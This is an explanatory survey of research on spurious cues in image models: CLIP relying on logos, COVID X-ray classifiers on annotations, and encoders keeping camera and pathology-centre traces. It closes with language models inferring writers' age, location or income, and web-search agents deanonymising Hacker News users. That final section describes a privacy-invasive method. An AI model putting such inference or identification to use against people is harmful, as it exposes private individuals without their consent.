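Suppose a network represents image $x$ by the numbers $\Phi_1(x),\dots,\Phi_h(x)$. The similarity of two images is the sum of the products of matching numbers. LRP divides each of these numbers among the patches of the image. If $R_i^{(k)}(x)$ is the share of number $k$ that goes to patch $i$, BiLRP scores a pair of patches as

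$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{h}\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x'),\qquad R_{ii'}=\sum_{k=1}^{h}R_i^{(k)}(x)\,R_{i'}^{(k)}(x')$$

For example, a network with one unit for writing and one for wheels might compare two pictures of trucks, each with one patch containing a logo and one containing the truck. In the first picture, the writing unit outputs 3, all from the logo, and the wheel unit outputs 2, all from the truck. In the second, the writing unit also outputs 3, but 2 comes from the logo and 1 from the truck's number plate, and the wheel unit outputs 1. The similarity is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. BiLRP assigns 6 to the pair of logos, 3 to the first logo paired with the second truck's number plate, and 2 to the pair of trucks. So 9 of the 11 points depend on writing, although both pictures show a truck.

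The pair scores add up exactly to the similarity in rectifier networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add to their units), but they may not in other networks.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer by training a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. BiLRP recovered the matching pairs better than three simpler methods. Photographs have no such known answer to check against. BiLRP also doesn't identify which property of a patch matters. A strong link between two printed labels might reflect the words, the typeface, or just a bright mark in a dark corner.

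### Chest X-rays from two sources

Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early months of the pandemic, when hospitals had few X-rays of COVID patients. They combined 2,597 older images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID, with 535 images from a GitHub collection that contributors had gathered from many places. All 342 positive images came from GitHub, as did 193 negative ones. They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation and tested it on different patients.

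The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged equally over positive and negative images. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the negative ones.

The source of an image was a strong clue to its label, since 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH. A classifier that recognised only the source, and answered "COVID" for everything from GitHub, would have scored about 82% on the full test set and 50% on its GitHub images. The real classifier beat both figures, so it had learned something beyond the source, but much less than its overall score suggests.

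The 40% figure comes from only 25 images, of which the classifier got 10 wrong. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%, and even 23% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic test.

BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of X-rays mainly to their printed annotations, and heatmaps of the classifier also highlighted such marks. The classifier tended to treat marks in the upper right corner, where the NIH images had them, as evidence against COVID. The COVID-negative GitHub images had different marks in different places, which could explain why the classifier so often misclassified them.

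This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not paint over the annotations and rerun the classifier. Other differences between the two collections, such as contrast or the patient's position, could also have contributed. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, cites a more direct test on other COVID classifiers. Some of them performed just as well when the lungs in the X-rays were covered, so they could not have depended on signs of disease in the lungs.

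### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general image models: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Like SimCLR, Barlow Twins learns by matching two altered copies of a photograph, but it uses a different method to prevent the network from giving every image the same representation. As a baseline, they used a network trained on ImageNet's labels. All four models used versions of the ResNet-50 architecture.

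For each model, the researchers trained one linear classifier to distinguish ImageNet's eight types of truck and another to distinguish its 16 types of fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a printed logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. On pictures of people holding fish, CLIP responded mainly to faces, and the other two unsupervised models responded mainly to bodies.

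To test the effect of the logo, the researchers added a similar one to all 400 test pictures of trucks. For the fish, they used an object detector to separate pictures with people from pictures without. People appear much more often with some fish than with others, so the researchers reweighted the pictures with people to keep those fish from dominating the score. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

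| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck experiment is the more convincing of the two, because the researchers changed only the logo. CLIP then classified 18 fewer of the 400 pictures correctly, a small drop, but its mistakes clearly show the cause. In 43 of its 78 errors on the altered pictures, it mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck. For each of the other models, such mistakes made up less than 15% of errors.

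The fish results are harder to interpret. Every model did worse on both subsets than on the full set. Since the full set is the two subsets together, this could only happen because of the reweighting. Some of the drop therefore comes from changing how much each fish counts, not from the presence of people. SimCLR did equally well with and without people, and only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present.

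The models' errors are better evidence that they rely on the people in the pictures. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified a fish in a picture with a person, they chose one of the six types that appear most often with people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. Many of those six are species that anglers hold up for the camera. Some also look alike, which could lead a model to confuse them without relying on people, but would not explain why the unsupervised models chose them more often.

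### A factory inspector that measured noise

Factories have many pictures of good products and few of defective ones, so they often use anomaly detection, which learns what normal products look like and flags anything unusual. The researchers built a very simple detector, D2Neighbors, that stores pictures of good products and measures how far a new picture is from the nearest ones. With $u_1,\dots,u_N$ as the stored pictures, its anomaly score is

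$$o(x)=-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}\Big)$$

This is a soft version of the smallest distance, where $\gamma$ controls how much the closest pictures dominate. A picture counts as defective if its score is above a threshold.

To find out what the score depends on, they divided each picture into cosine waves $v_k$, from broad gradients to patterns that change with every pixel. Because the waves are at right angles to one another and together can reproduce any picture, the squared distance splits exactly into a part for each wave:

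$$\|x-u_j\|^2=\sum_k\big(v_k\cdot(x-u_j)\big)^2$$

The real defects showed up mostly in the middle range, but a good part of the score came from the finest patterns, such as wood grain, specks on a pill or single hairs on a toothbrush.

The noise had been helping the detector find defects. The researchers had shrunk the original pictures with a crude method that keeps one pixel and discards its neighbours, which leaves jagged detail. They then simulated a factory switching to a better method, which averages neighbouring pixels. The detector missed 26% of defects after the switch, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

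Suppose the threshold is 10, a defect adds 4 to the distance, and noise adds 8. The distance is then 12, so the detector raises an alarm. If the noise in the new picture is independent of the noise in the stored ones, smoothing the new picture removes about half of the noise's contribution. The distance drops to about 8, and the detector misses the same defect.

These averages cover only five of the 15 products in the dataset, chosen because the detector had originally done well on them. That probably makes the fall look somewhat larger than it would on a random set of products. But PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, also did worse. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on average, and from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes.

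### Repairs inside the model

Kauffmann and colleagues changed the underlying models rather than correcting each classifier separately, because anyone who built a new classifier on the same representation would have had to repeat the correction.

In CLIP, they removed some of the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces across an image. Removing five of these maps raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original pictures at 85.2%. Removing ten gave 85.0% on both. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% on both, presumably because some of those maps also helped to recognise trucks.

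The repair also supports the diagnosis, since accuracy would not have recovered if the text features were unrelated to the errors. But as with the attention heads in later CLIP models, the repair probably makes the model worse at reading, which the truck test doesn't measure.

To fix the detectors, the researchers only had to blur every picture before building the model and again whenever they used it. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old resizing and 0.93 with the new. PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96, better than before the change in resizing. A blur could hide a very fine scratch, but it barely hurt detection on these five products.

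The study offers no fix for the X-ray classifier or for reliance on the people in the fish pictures. A cue that occupies its own region or frequency range is easier to remove than one mixed in with the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested methods that use explanations to guide a classifier's training. They reduced reliance on planted patches and backgrounds more dependably than reliance on colour, which also covers the object.

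### The learning method or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models come less from the data than from the learning method. The models used different cues on the same test pictures, and each cue suits the way its model learned. Logos and faces help CLIP find the right caption. A person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both random crops that SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match. The supervised network's performance was also generally steadier when the cue stopped being useful.

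But CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, and the other three models from ImageNet. The experiment therefore can't show whether CLIP responds to logos because it learned to match pictures with captions or because those pictures and captions contain so much repeated text.

Training data matter a great deal, even when the learning method stays the same. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models with the same method on different data. The model trained only on pictures containing text was the best at spotting words, but it reached just 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 16.2% for a model trained only on pictures without detected text.

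The supervised baseline is a closer comparison for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, but it had learned from ImageNet's labels, which include the same trucks and fish as in the test. This gave it an advantage, because one would expect those labels to make it pay more attention to fish. A fairer baseline would have learned from labels for other things.

The supervised network also lost accuracy on the fish subsets, falling from 86.2% to 84.2% on pictures with people and to 81.9% on pictures without. SimCLR lost 3.6 points with people and 3.8 without, so the supervised network's 4.3-point loss on pictures without people was slightly larger.

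Supervised models can show these effects too. Kauffmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found supervised models relying on the garbage truck logo, which suggests that the cue was already available in ImageNet. Eberle and colleagues found that VGG-16, an older image classifier, gave nearby frames of a football video similar representations partly because of a corner flag behind the player.

The two-digit experiment by Chen, Luo and Li is the best evidence that the method is to blame. A large digit suppressed a small one in SimCLR, but not in a supervised network trained on the same pictures. SimCLR was still about 99% accurate on pictures with up to eight digits of equal size, which suggests that a person is most likely to suppress the fish when the person takes up much more of the picture than the fish does.

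The training objective can't be the whole explanation, however. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proves that a model can reach the lowest contrastive loss whether it keeps or suppresses a feature. Which of these happens must therefore depend on something else, such as the architecture, the course of training, or how the data are cropped and chosen.

The defect detector is the clearest example in support of the researchers' view, because squared pixel distance includes noise no matter what the pictures show. But crude resizing had introduced the noise, and removing it from the data fixed the problem.

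A cleaner comparison would be to train the same architecture with each method on the same captioned pictures, several times from different starting points. The training would then be repeated on a copy of the data with the logos painted out, or with people appearing equally often beside every kind of fish. If models trained with CLIP's method used logos only when the training data contained them, and models trained with SimCLR's method never did, the method and the data would both be necessary causes. The existing evidence favours this outcome, because SimCLR does not match images to captions, and the results of Lin and colleagues suggest that CLIP responds less to text in images when its training data contain less of it.

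The diagnosis also depends on heatmaps, which can mislead. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues and tested three kinds of explanation. The explanations were ineffective at revealing a cue the user didn't already know about, especially if the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes indicated a cue that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some methods, and proposes a way to measure how well an explanation method detects an unknown cue.

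Kauffmann and colleagues backed up the heatmaps for CLIP's logo and the detector's noise by changing the pictures and the models. No such test supports the heatmaps for the X-ray annotations or the people holding fish.

### Searching for cues without labels for them

BiLRP doesn't require anyone to name a cue beforehand, but a person still has to look at pairs of pictures and notice what they have in common. Several groups tried to automate more of this work in 2026.

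Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from a classifier's mistakes. They divide its activations into about ten concepts per class, then work out how the activations of a misclassified picture would have to change to correct the answer. If the classifier missed a waterbird, and the correction switches on "sea", the classifier probably expects waterbirds to be at sea. If it wrongly called a picture a waterbird, the correction should switch "sea" off. The score for a concept is

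$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{missed}}+E_{\text{false alarm}})$$

where $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the share of missed cases in which the correction adds the concept, minus the share in which it removes it. $E_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the reverse for false alarms.

The researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Suppressing high-scoring concepts raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The method needs labels for the birds but not for the backgrounds, although the researchers used known backgrounds to choose the cut-off score.

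With the same settings on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, accuracy on the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The known cue was gender, but the method mostly found features such as the shape and length of hair. The method also works only if the classifier makes enough mistakes on the available pictures.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely appear in its pictures. They train transcoders across all the layers of a vision transformer and read the connections between concepts from the weights. In a supervised model, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier work had identified both.

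The rule would probably miss the people in pictures of certain fish, because it classes concepts that are both influential and common as causal. Chen, Li and Peng try to reduce this risk by combining pictures from three datasets, but that helps only if the cue is less common in some of them. They also removed background cues from a classifier built on CLIP, raising its accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%, but they used training pictures already sorted by background to do so.

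*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find unintended patterns in models like CLIP that rank pictures by how well they match a phrase. The method doesn't require class labels or mistakes by the model. A second model writes a caption for every picture, and software extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. If 50% of all the pictures show someone smiling, but 80% of the top matches for "person" show someone smiling, the ranking favours smiles.

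The captioning model will make mistakes. If it mentions a smile for a share $\alpha$ of smiling people and a share $\beta$ of everyone else, the expected difference that the method measures is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 30 points would appear as 18. The direction is still right as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. This also assumes that the captioning model is equally reliable on the top matches and on the rest, which may not hold if it has the same biases as the ranking model.

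When asked for a "person" from a set of face photographs, one model ranked Asian women, Asian men and smiling people higher than expected from their numbers in the set. Across several models, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction in a second set of photographs. This is good evidence that the associations come from the models and not just from one collection. The result doesn't prove that a smile itself raises the ranking, since smiling photographs may also be better lit or more carefully posed.

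SPELUNKA can find only what a caption mentions. It might well have found the people holding fish, and perhaps the printed letters on the X-rays, but no ordinary caption would describe the pixel noise that the defect detector relied on.

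## Camera and file traces in image representations

The pixel noise that caused errors in the factory defect detector came from how the pictures were resized. Lenses, sensors and compression software leave many other marks, such as the colour fringes reported in 2015, that are usually too faint for a person to notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders for traces of how a camera took each picture and how software processed it. Many encoders kept such traces, especially those trained like CLIP, and in some tests the traces changed which pictures an encoder treated as similar.

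### Three families of encoder and twelve parameters

Eleven of the encoders are supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Twelve are self-supervised models from the DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 series, which learned from pictures alone. The other 24 learned by matching pictures with captions. They include OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, and Google's SigLIP, which uses a different loss. Ramos and colleagues used all 47 without further training.

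Four of the parameters describe what software does to a file. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and the researchers combined three quality settings with two ways of storing colour to get six classes. They used three strengths of sharpening, three resizing options (unchanged, half size or double size), and four versions of interpolation, the formula that computes new pixels during resizing. Since anyone can apply these operations to any picture, the researchers used ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

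The other eight parameters describe the camera and its settings: the maker, the model, the model among smartphones only, whether the camera is a smartphone, the exposure time, the aperture, the focal length, and the sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO). Most research datasets lack this information, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs that still had the camera's record of its settings. The photographs were taken between January 2000 and August 2024, with at most ten per photographer per month.

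They also took 730 pairs of photographs. Both photographs in a pair show the same scene from the same angle, but one was taken with a smartphone, usually from 2018 or later, and the other with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier.

### Hiding the subject, and a correction

To look for traces, Ramos and colleagues trained linear probes on each encoder's representation. Photographers choose camera settings to suit the subject, so if most bird pictures come from long lenses, a probe for focal length could succeed just by recognising birds. To guard against this, the researchers covered the middle 95% of each Flickr picture, leaving a border too thin for the encoders to recognise ImageNet's categories. They also kept each photographer's pictures out of the test set if any were used for training. The probes did better when more of the picture was visible, which suggests that the subject reveals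 some of the settings.

The conference version of the paper applied its masks too early. Ramos and colleagues covered 90% of each picture before each encoder's standard preprocessing resized and cropped it differently. The corrected version gives every encoder the same crop and then applies the mask.

The order of masking and cropping matters. A central mask over 90% of a picture's area leaves a strip along each edge only about 2.5% as wide as the picture. Many encoders trim about 6% from each edge, so with the mask applied first, they would have received only the mask. This probably explains why self-supervised encoders seemed to hold so little camera information in the conference version. In the corrected results, they predict camera settings well above chance, and they do best on some settings.

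### What the probes recovered

The results for file processing are clearer. With some CLIP-like encoders, a probe identified JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 17%, 33% and 33% respectively. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected by chance. Many supervised encoders also did well, mostly those built on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

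Random guessing among nine camera makers would be about 11% accurate. Every CLIP-like encoder exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. Some supervised encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. These predictions are weak for any single photograph, but the probes were limited to 5% of each picture.

Ramos and colleagues also looked at each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar representations. In a large CLIP model, 70.0% of these neighbours came from the same type of camera as the photograph (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% in DINOv2. The gap was much smaller between SigLIP (59.0%), which, like CLIP, learns from images and text, and MoCo v3 (58.3%), which, like DINOv2, learns from images alone. This test used unmasked pictures, so some of the agreement may come from what people tend to photograph with their phones.

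### When a trace outweighs the subject

As with the sentiment unit, a successful probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether it does any harm, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the training set. They compared an arrangement in which only training pictures of the right class had the same processing as the test picture with one in which only pictures of the wrong classes did.

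Suppose two pictures of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.60, two pictures of different kinds have a similarity of 0.57, and sharing a compression setting adds 0.05. If all the pictures have the same setting, the right class scores higher, 0.65 to 0.62. If only the wrong class shares the query picture's setting, the wrong class scores higher, 0.62 to 0.60.

For one query to a CLIP-like ConvNeXt model, four of the ten nearest neighbours were of the right class when all the pictures had the same compression. The number rose to eight when only the right class shared the query's compression, and fell to two when only the wrong classes did. This model was one of the most affected. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured a more ordinary case, a supervised ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher when only the right class shared the query's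 compression than when only the wrong classes did. The same gap for resizing was 4.2 points.

Ramos and colleagues found the largest effects in CLIP-like encoders and the smallest in self-supervised ones. When they assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. The harm therefore depends on the processing being correlated with class. This can happen in practice, as when all the positive COVID X-rays came from one collection.

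The paired photographs provide a similar test for cameras. Given a picture from one type of camera, the encoder had to find its partner from the other type among unrelated pictures. If the unrelated pictures came from the same type of camera as the partner, some encoders found the partner almost every time. If they came from the same type as the given picture, the success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85%. Subject matter can't explain the drop, since both pictures in a pair show the same scene. But phones and old cameras differ in colour and contrast, so the encoder may be responding partly to visible differences.

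### Whether distortion in training explains the difference

Ramos and colleagues suggest that CLIP-like models keep more traces because their training hardly distorts the images. CLIP's training only crops them, while DINOv2's also shifts their colours, blurs them and converts some to greyscale, which destroys much of the fine detail that carries a trace.

Removing camera and compression traces is particularly important in self-supervised training, because two crops of one photograph share these traces just as they share colours. Matching pictures with captions rewards the traces less directly, since captions rarely describe JPEG quality, but CLIP's training also does little to remove them.

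To test the explanation, the researchers trained a CLIP-like model on about 15 million captioned pictures, with and without DINOv2's colour distortions and blurring, once from scratch and once starting from a trained model. Distorting and blurring the pictures greatly reduced both the probes' accuracy on file processing and the effect of processing on classification. The effect was smaller and less consistent for camera settings.

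This is good evidence that distortions remove traces, but distortions can't explain all the differences between encoders. Ramos and colleagues point out that SigLIP is trained without heavy distortions and still encodes less about JPEG compression than other CLIP-like models. Among the supervised encoders, the ConvNeXt and vision transformer models were all trained on the same large version of ImageNet, yet the ConvNeXts generally kept more traces. They also took larger input images, so the cause could be the architecture, the resolution or some other part of the training.

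### Links between settings and subjects

A trace can survive training if it isn't distorted, but that doesn't explain why a network would come to rely on it. Stojnić and colleagues propose that the traces help predict labels and captions. In the LAION collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

They tested this by linking ImageNet classes to compression settings. They randomly assigned each of the 1,000 classes one of 22 settings, then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. When $p$ is 100%, the setting alone narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45, which would lower the loss from ln 1,000 = 6.9 to about 3.8 without the network recognising any object.

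As $p$ rose, probes on the trained ResNet-50 predicted compression more accurately. They also got better at predicting resizing, camera maker and aperture, although the researchers had linked only compression to the classes. With a strong link, the network became worse at classifying ordinary test images but better at classifying images compressed like its training data. The results were similar for two vision transformers, and when the researchers used resizing instead of compression.

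Probes at different depths suggest how this happens. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, compression information was easiest to read after the third of five blocks of layers, then became harder to read. In a network trained with a strong link, it kept getting easier to read up to the last block.

To test the role of captions, Stojnić and colleagues trained small CLIP-like models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures, chosen so that camera settings were strongly, normally or weakly associated with the caption's topic. The strong association made camera type interfere more with finding the right picture, and the weak one tended to make it interfere less. The probe results were less clear.

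These experiments show that links between traces and classes in the data can make a network more sensitive to traces. It is less certain that such links cause most of the sensitivity in ordinary models. The natural association between compression and class in ImageNet is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.1 for a planted link with $p$ at 10%.

Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings. It was about as sensitive to processing as a network trained on real photographs, which makes the explanation more doubtful. The researchers suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training images. A simpler possibility is that networks keep fine detail unless something in training removes it.

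The result for $p = 0$ fits both explanations. Compression then had no link to class, and probes could barely detect the compression. That seems to count against this simpler account, but recompressing every picture at random is itself a mild distortion.

### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The first added DINOv2's distortions during training. The second kept the trained network fixed and added a single linear layer after it. They trained a classifier to predict the compression setting from the layer's output, then trained the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible while keeping its output close to the original representation. They repeated these two steps ten times.

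The first three columns of figures in the table give the probes' accuracy, for which guessing would give 17%, 33% and 11%, respectively. The compression and resizing gaps are the differences in accuracy between the two neighbour arrangements, and the camera gap is the difference between the two searches for a paired photograph, all in percentage points.

| Remedy | Compression | Resizing | Camera maker | Object accuracy | Compression gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
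|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 63.4 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Distortions | 30.7 | 53.1 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 56.1 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 46.9 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

With both remedies, probes could still detect all three traces better than chance, but processing hardly affected classification any more. Object recognition accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The added layer also reduced the other traces, even though it was trained only on compression settings.

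Distortions also raised the network's accuracy on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to weaker reliance on traces, but many sketches have no colour, so turning training pictures grey may have helped directly. That explanation doesn't apply to the added layer, which also improved results on unusual pictures for many of the most sensitive encoders, though it sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

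Removing traces isn't always desirable. Networks trained with a strong planted link were better at telling generated pictures from real ones than the ordinary ResNet-50, which averaged 57.3% (chance is 50%).

### Hospital traces in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories use different stains, procedures and scanners, so images of the slides tend to look different from one hospital to another. Pathology foundation models are large encoders trained on these images, mostly by self-supervised learning. Developers reuse the models to build diagnostic tools.

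De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on slides from five medical centres and five types of cancer. The slides covered 20 of the 25 possible combinations of centre and cancer type. For each combination, they took ten small patches from each of ten slides, for a total of 2,000 patches.

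For every patch $i$, they found the $k=50$ patches with the most similar representations and computed a robustness index:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

Here $y$ is the cancer type, $c$ is the centre, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If on average 30 of the 50 neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. With these 20 combinations, randomly picked neighbours would match on cancer type and on centre equally often, about 21% of the time, so an index below 1 means that the centre has more influence than the cancer type.

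Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the earlier version's 0.84. A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's representation identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

De Jong and colleagues also examined a nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes on breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. They counted how often the neighbours with the wrong cancer label came from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The rate expected by chance was 20%, but for the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2 it was over 95%, so information about the centre was contributing to wrong answers.

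Models that identified the cancer type more accurately also tended to identify the centre more accurately. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the models' success with cancer types depends on recognising the centre. That seems unlikely to be the main reason in this dataset, because knowing only the centre would give 25% accuracy on cancer type, no better than always answering "breast". It is more likely that the better models represent more of everything in the picture, including the stain.

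The problem persists in newer models. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which the features of several pathology models encoded the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another measure of robustness and applies it to 20 models. The models ranked in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90, so a model's robustness seems to be fairly stable across datasets.

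Distorting the training images also seems to help. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strongly distorted images to train a small add-on to a pathology model, and found fewer signs of which dataset an image came from. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead trains ten existing models further and tests them on slides from 34 medical centres.

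*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour and concluded that some of them, including UNI-v2 and TITAN, give more weight to biology than to stain or scanner. But even the best models were 6 to 10% less accurate on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a small number of slides stained elsewhere to the classifier's training data removed much of that loss without changing the underlying model.

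## What language models pick up about the writer

Age, region, education and mood all affect which words people choose, so a model predicting the next word can lower its loss by inferring these traits. The sentiment unit reported in 2017 was an early example of a model picking up the writer's mood. Later models can often estimate a writer's age, home town or income from remarks on unrelated subjects.

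### Why guessing the writer lowers the loss

If $a$ stands for a possible kind of writer, the probability of the next word $w$ is

$$p(w\mid \text{text})=\sum_a p(a\mid \text{text})\;p(w\mid \text{text},a)$$

The first factor is how likely each kind of writer is, given the text so far. The second is how likely that writer is to use $w$ next.

For example, a commenter might complain about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used especially in Melbourne. To use invented numbers, suppose 2% of a forum's commenters live in Melbourne, and one in 1,000 of their comments mentions a hook turn, compared with one in 100,000 from everybody else. If a comment mentions a hook turn, the probability that its writer lives in Melbourne rises from 2% to 67%.

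Suppose the comment continues "so I usually take the", and that the next word is "tram" 30% of the time for people in Melbourne and 2% of the time for others. The phrase raises the probability of "tram" from 2.6% to about 21%. If the next word is "tram", the surprise drops from 5.3 bits to 2.3. If it is another word, the model does slightly worse than it would have without the phrase. On average, the phrase reduces the surprise on this word by about 0.39 bits.

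A model could predict the next word just as well by learning that "hook turn" makes "tram" more likely, without representing where the writer lives. But linking 100 regional cues directly to 1,000 regional words takes 100,000 associations, while linking the cues to a guess about the region, and that guess to the words, takes only 1,100. This is some reason to expect training to favour a representation of the writer, though it is harder to determine whether a given model has one.

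### What GPT-4 inferred from Reddit comments

The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization*. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this ability, using 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They labelled the profiles by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three ranked guesses per attribute.

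GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and least accurate for education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). It scored 86.2% on location, which it had to name without a list of options. Larger models tended to do better. Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion weights and 66% with 70 billion.

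Staab and colleagues describe this as close to human performance, at about a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. GPT-4 was scored against the human labels, so the study measures how often it agreed with the labellers, not how often either was right about the real person. The labellers also had an advantage, since they could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. They needed the forum names for 51 labels, and GPT-4 matched many of those from the comments alone. GPT-4 also beat all earlier methods on a 2018 competition dataset that came with its own labels.

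The accuracy figures also leave out attributes the labellers couldn't infer. Eight attributes for each of 520 profiles would make 4,160 labels, but the test used only the 1,066 of which the labellers were at least "quite certain". The 85.5% success rate therefore applies to roughly the quarter of attributes that a careful person could already infer from the profile. A randomly chosen attribute of a randomly chosen user would be much harder to infer.

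Removing the obvious clues only partly prevented these inferences. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that deletes details such as places, names, dates and ages. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for attributes the labellers had found very easy to infer, but by only 7.7 points for those they had found hardest. The last figure rests on very few cases, since the percentages fit nine correct answers out of 13 before the deletions and eight after. The pattern at the easier levels is more reliable, and it makes sense because the software removes explicit details such as "Melbourne" but leaves indirect clues such as "hook turn".

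### From attributes to names, and back to exam answers

By 2026, AI agents could work out a person's name from a summary of their online posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers and gave agents with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agents correctly identified 226 of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right.

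The agents mostly matched facts about people's work and interests against public pages, so this tests detective work more than sensitivity to style. Lermen and colleagues also point out that people who link their real names are probably easier to find than people who try to hide. When the researchers required 99% of its answers to be right, a related method found 45.1% of the matches between Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn pages, but only 2.8% in a harder test that matched accounts of the same person across film forums on Reddit.

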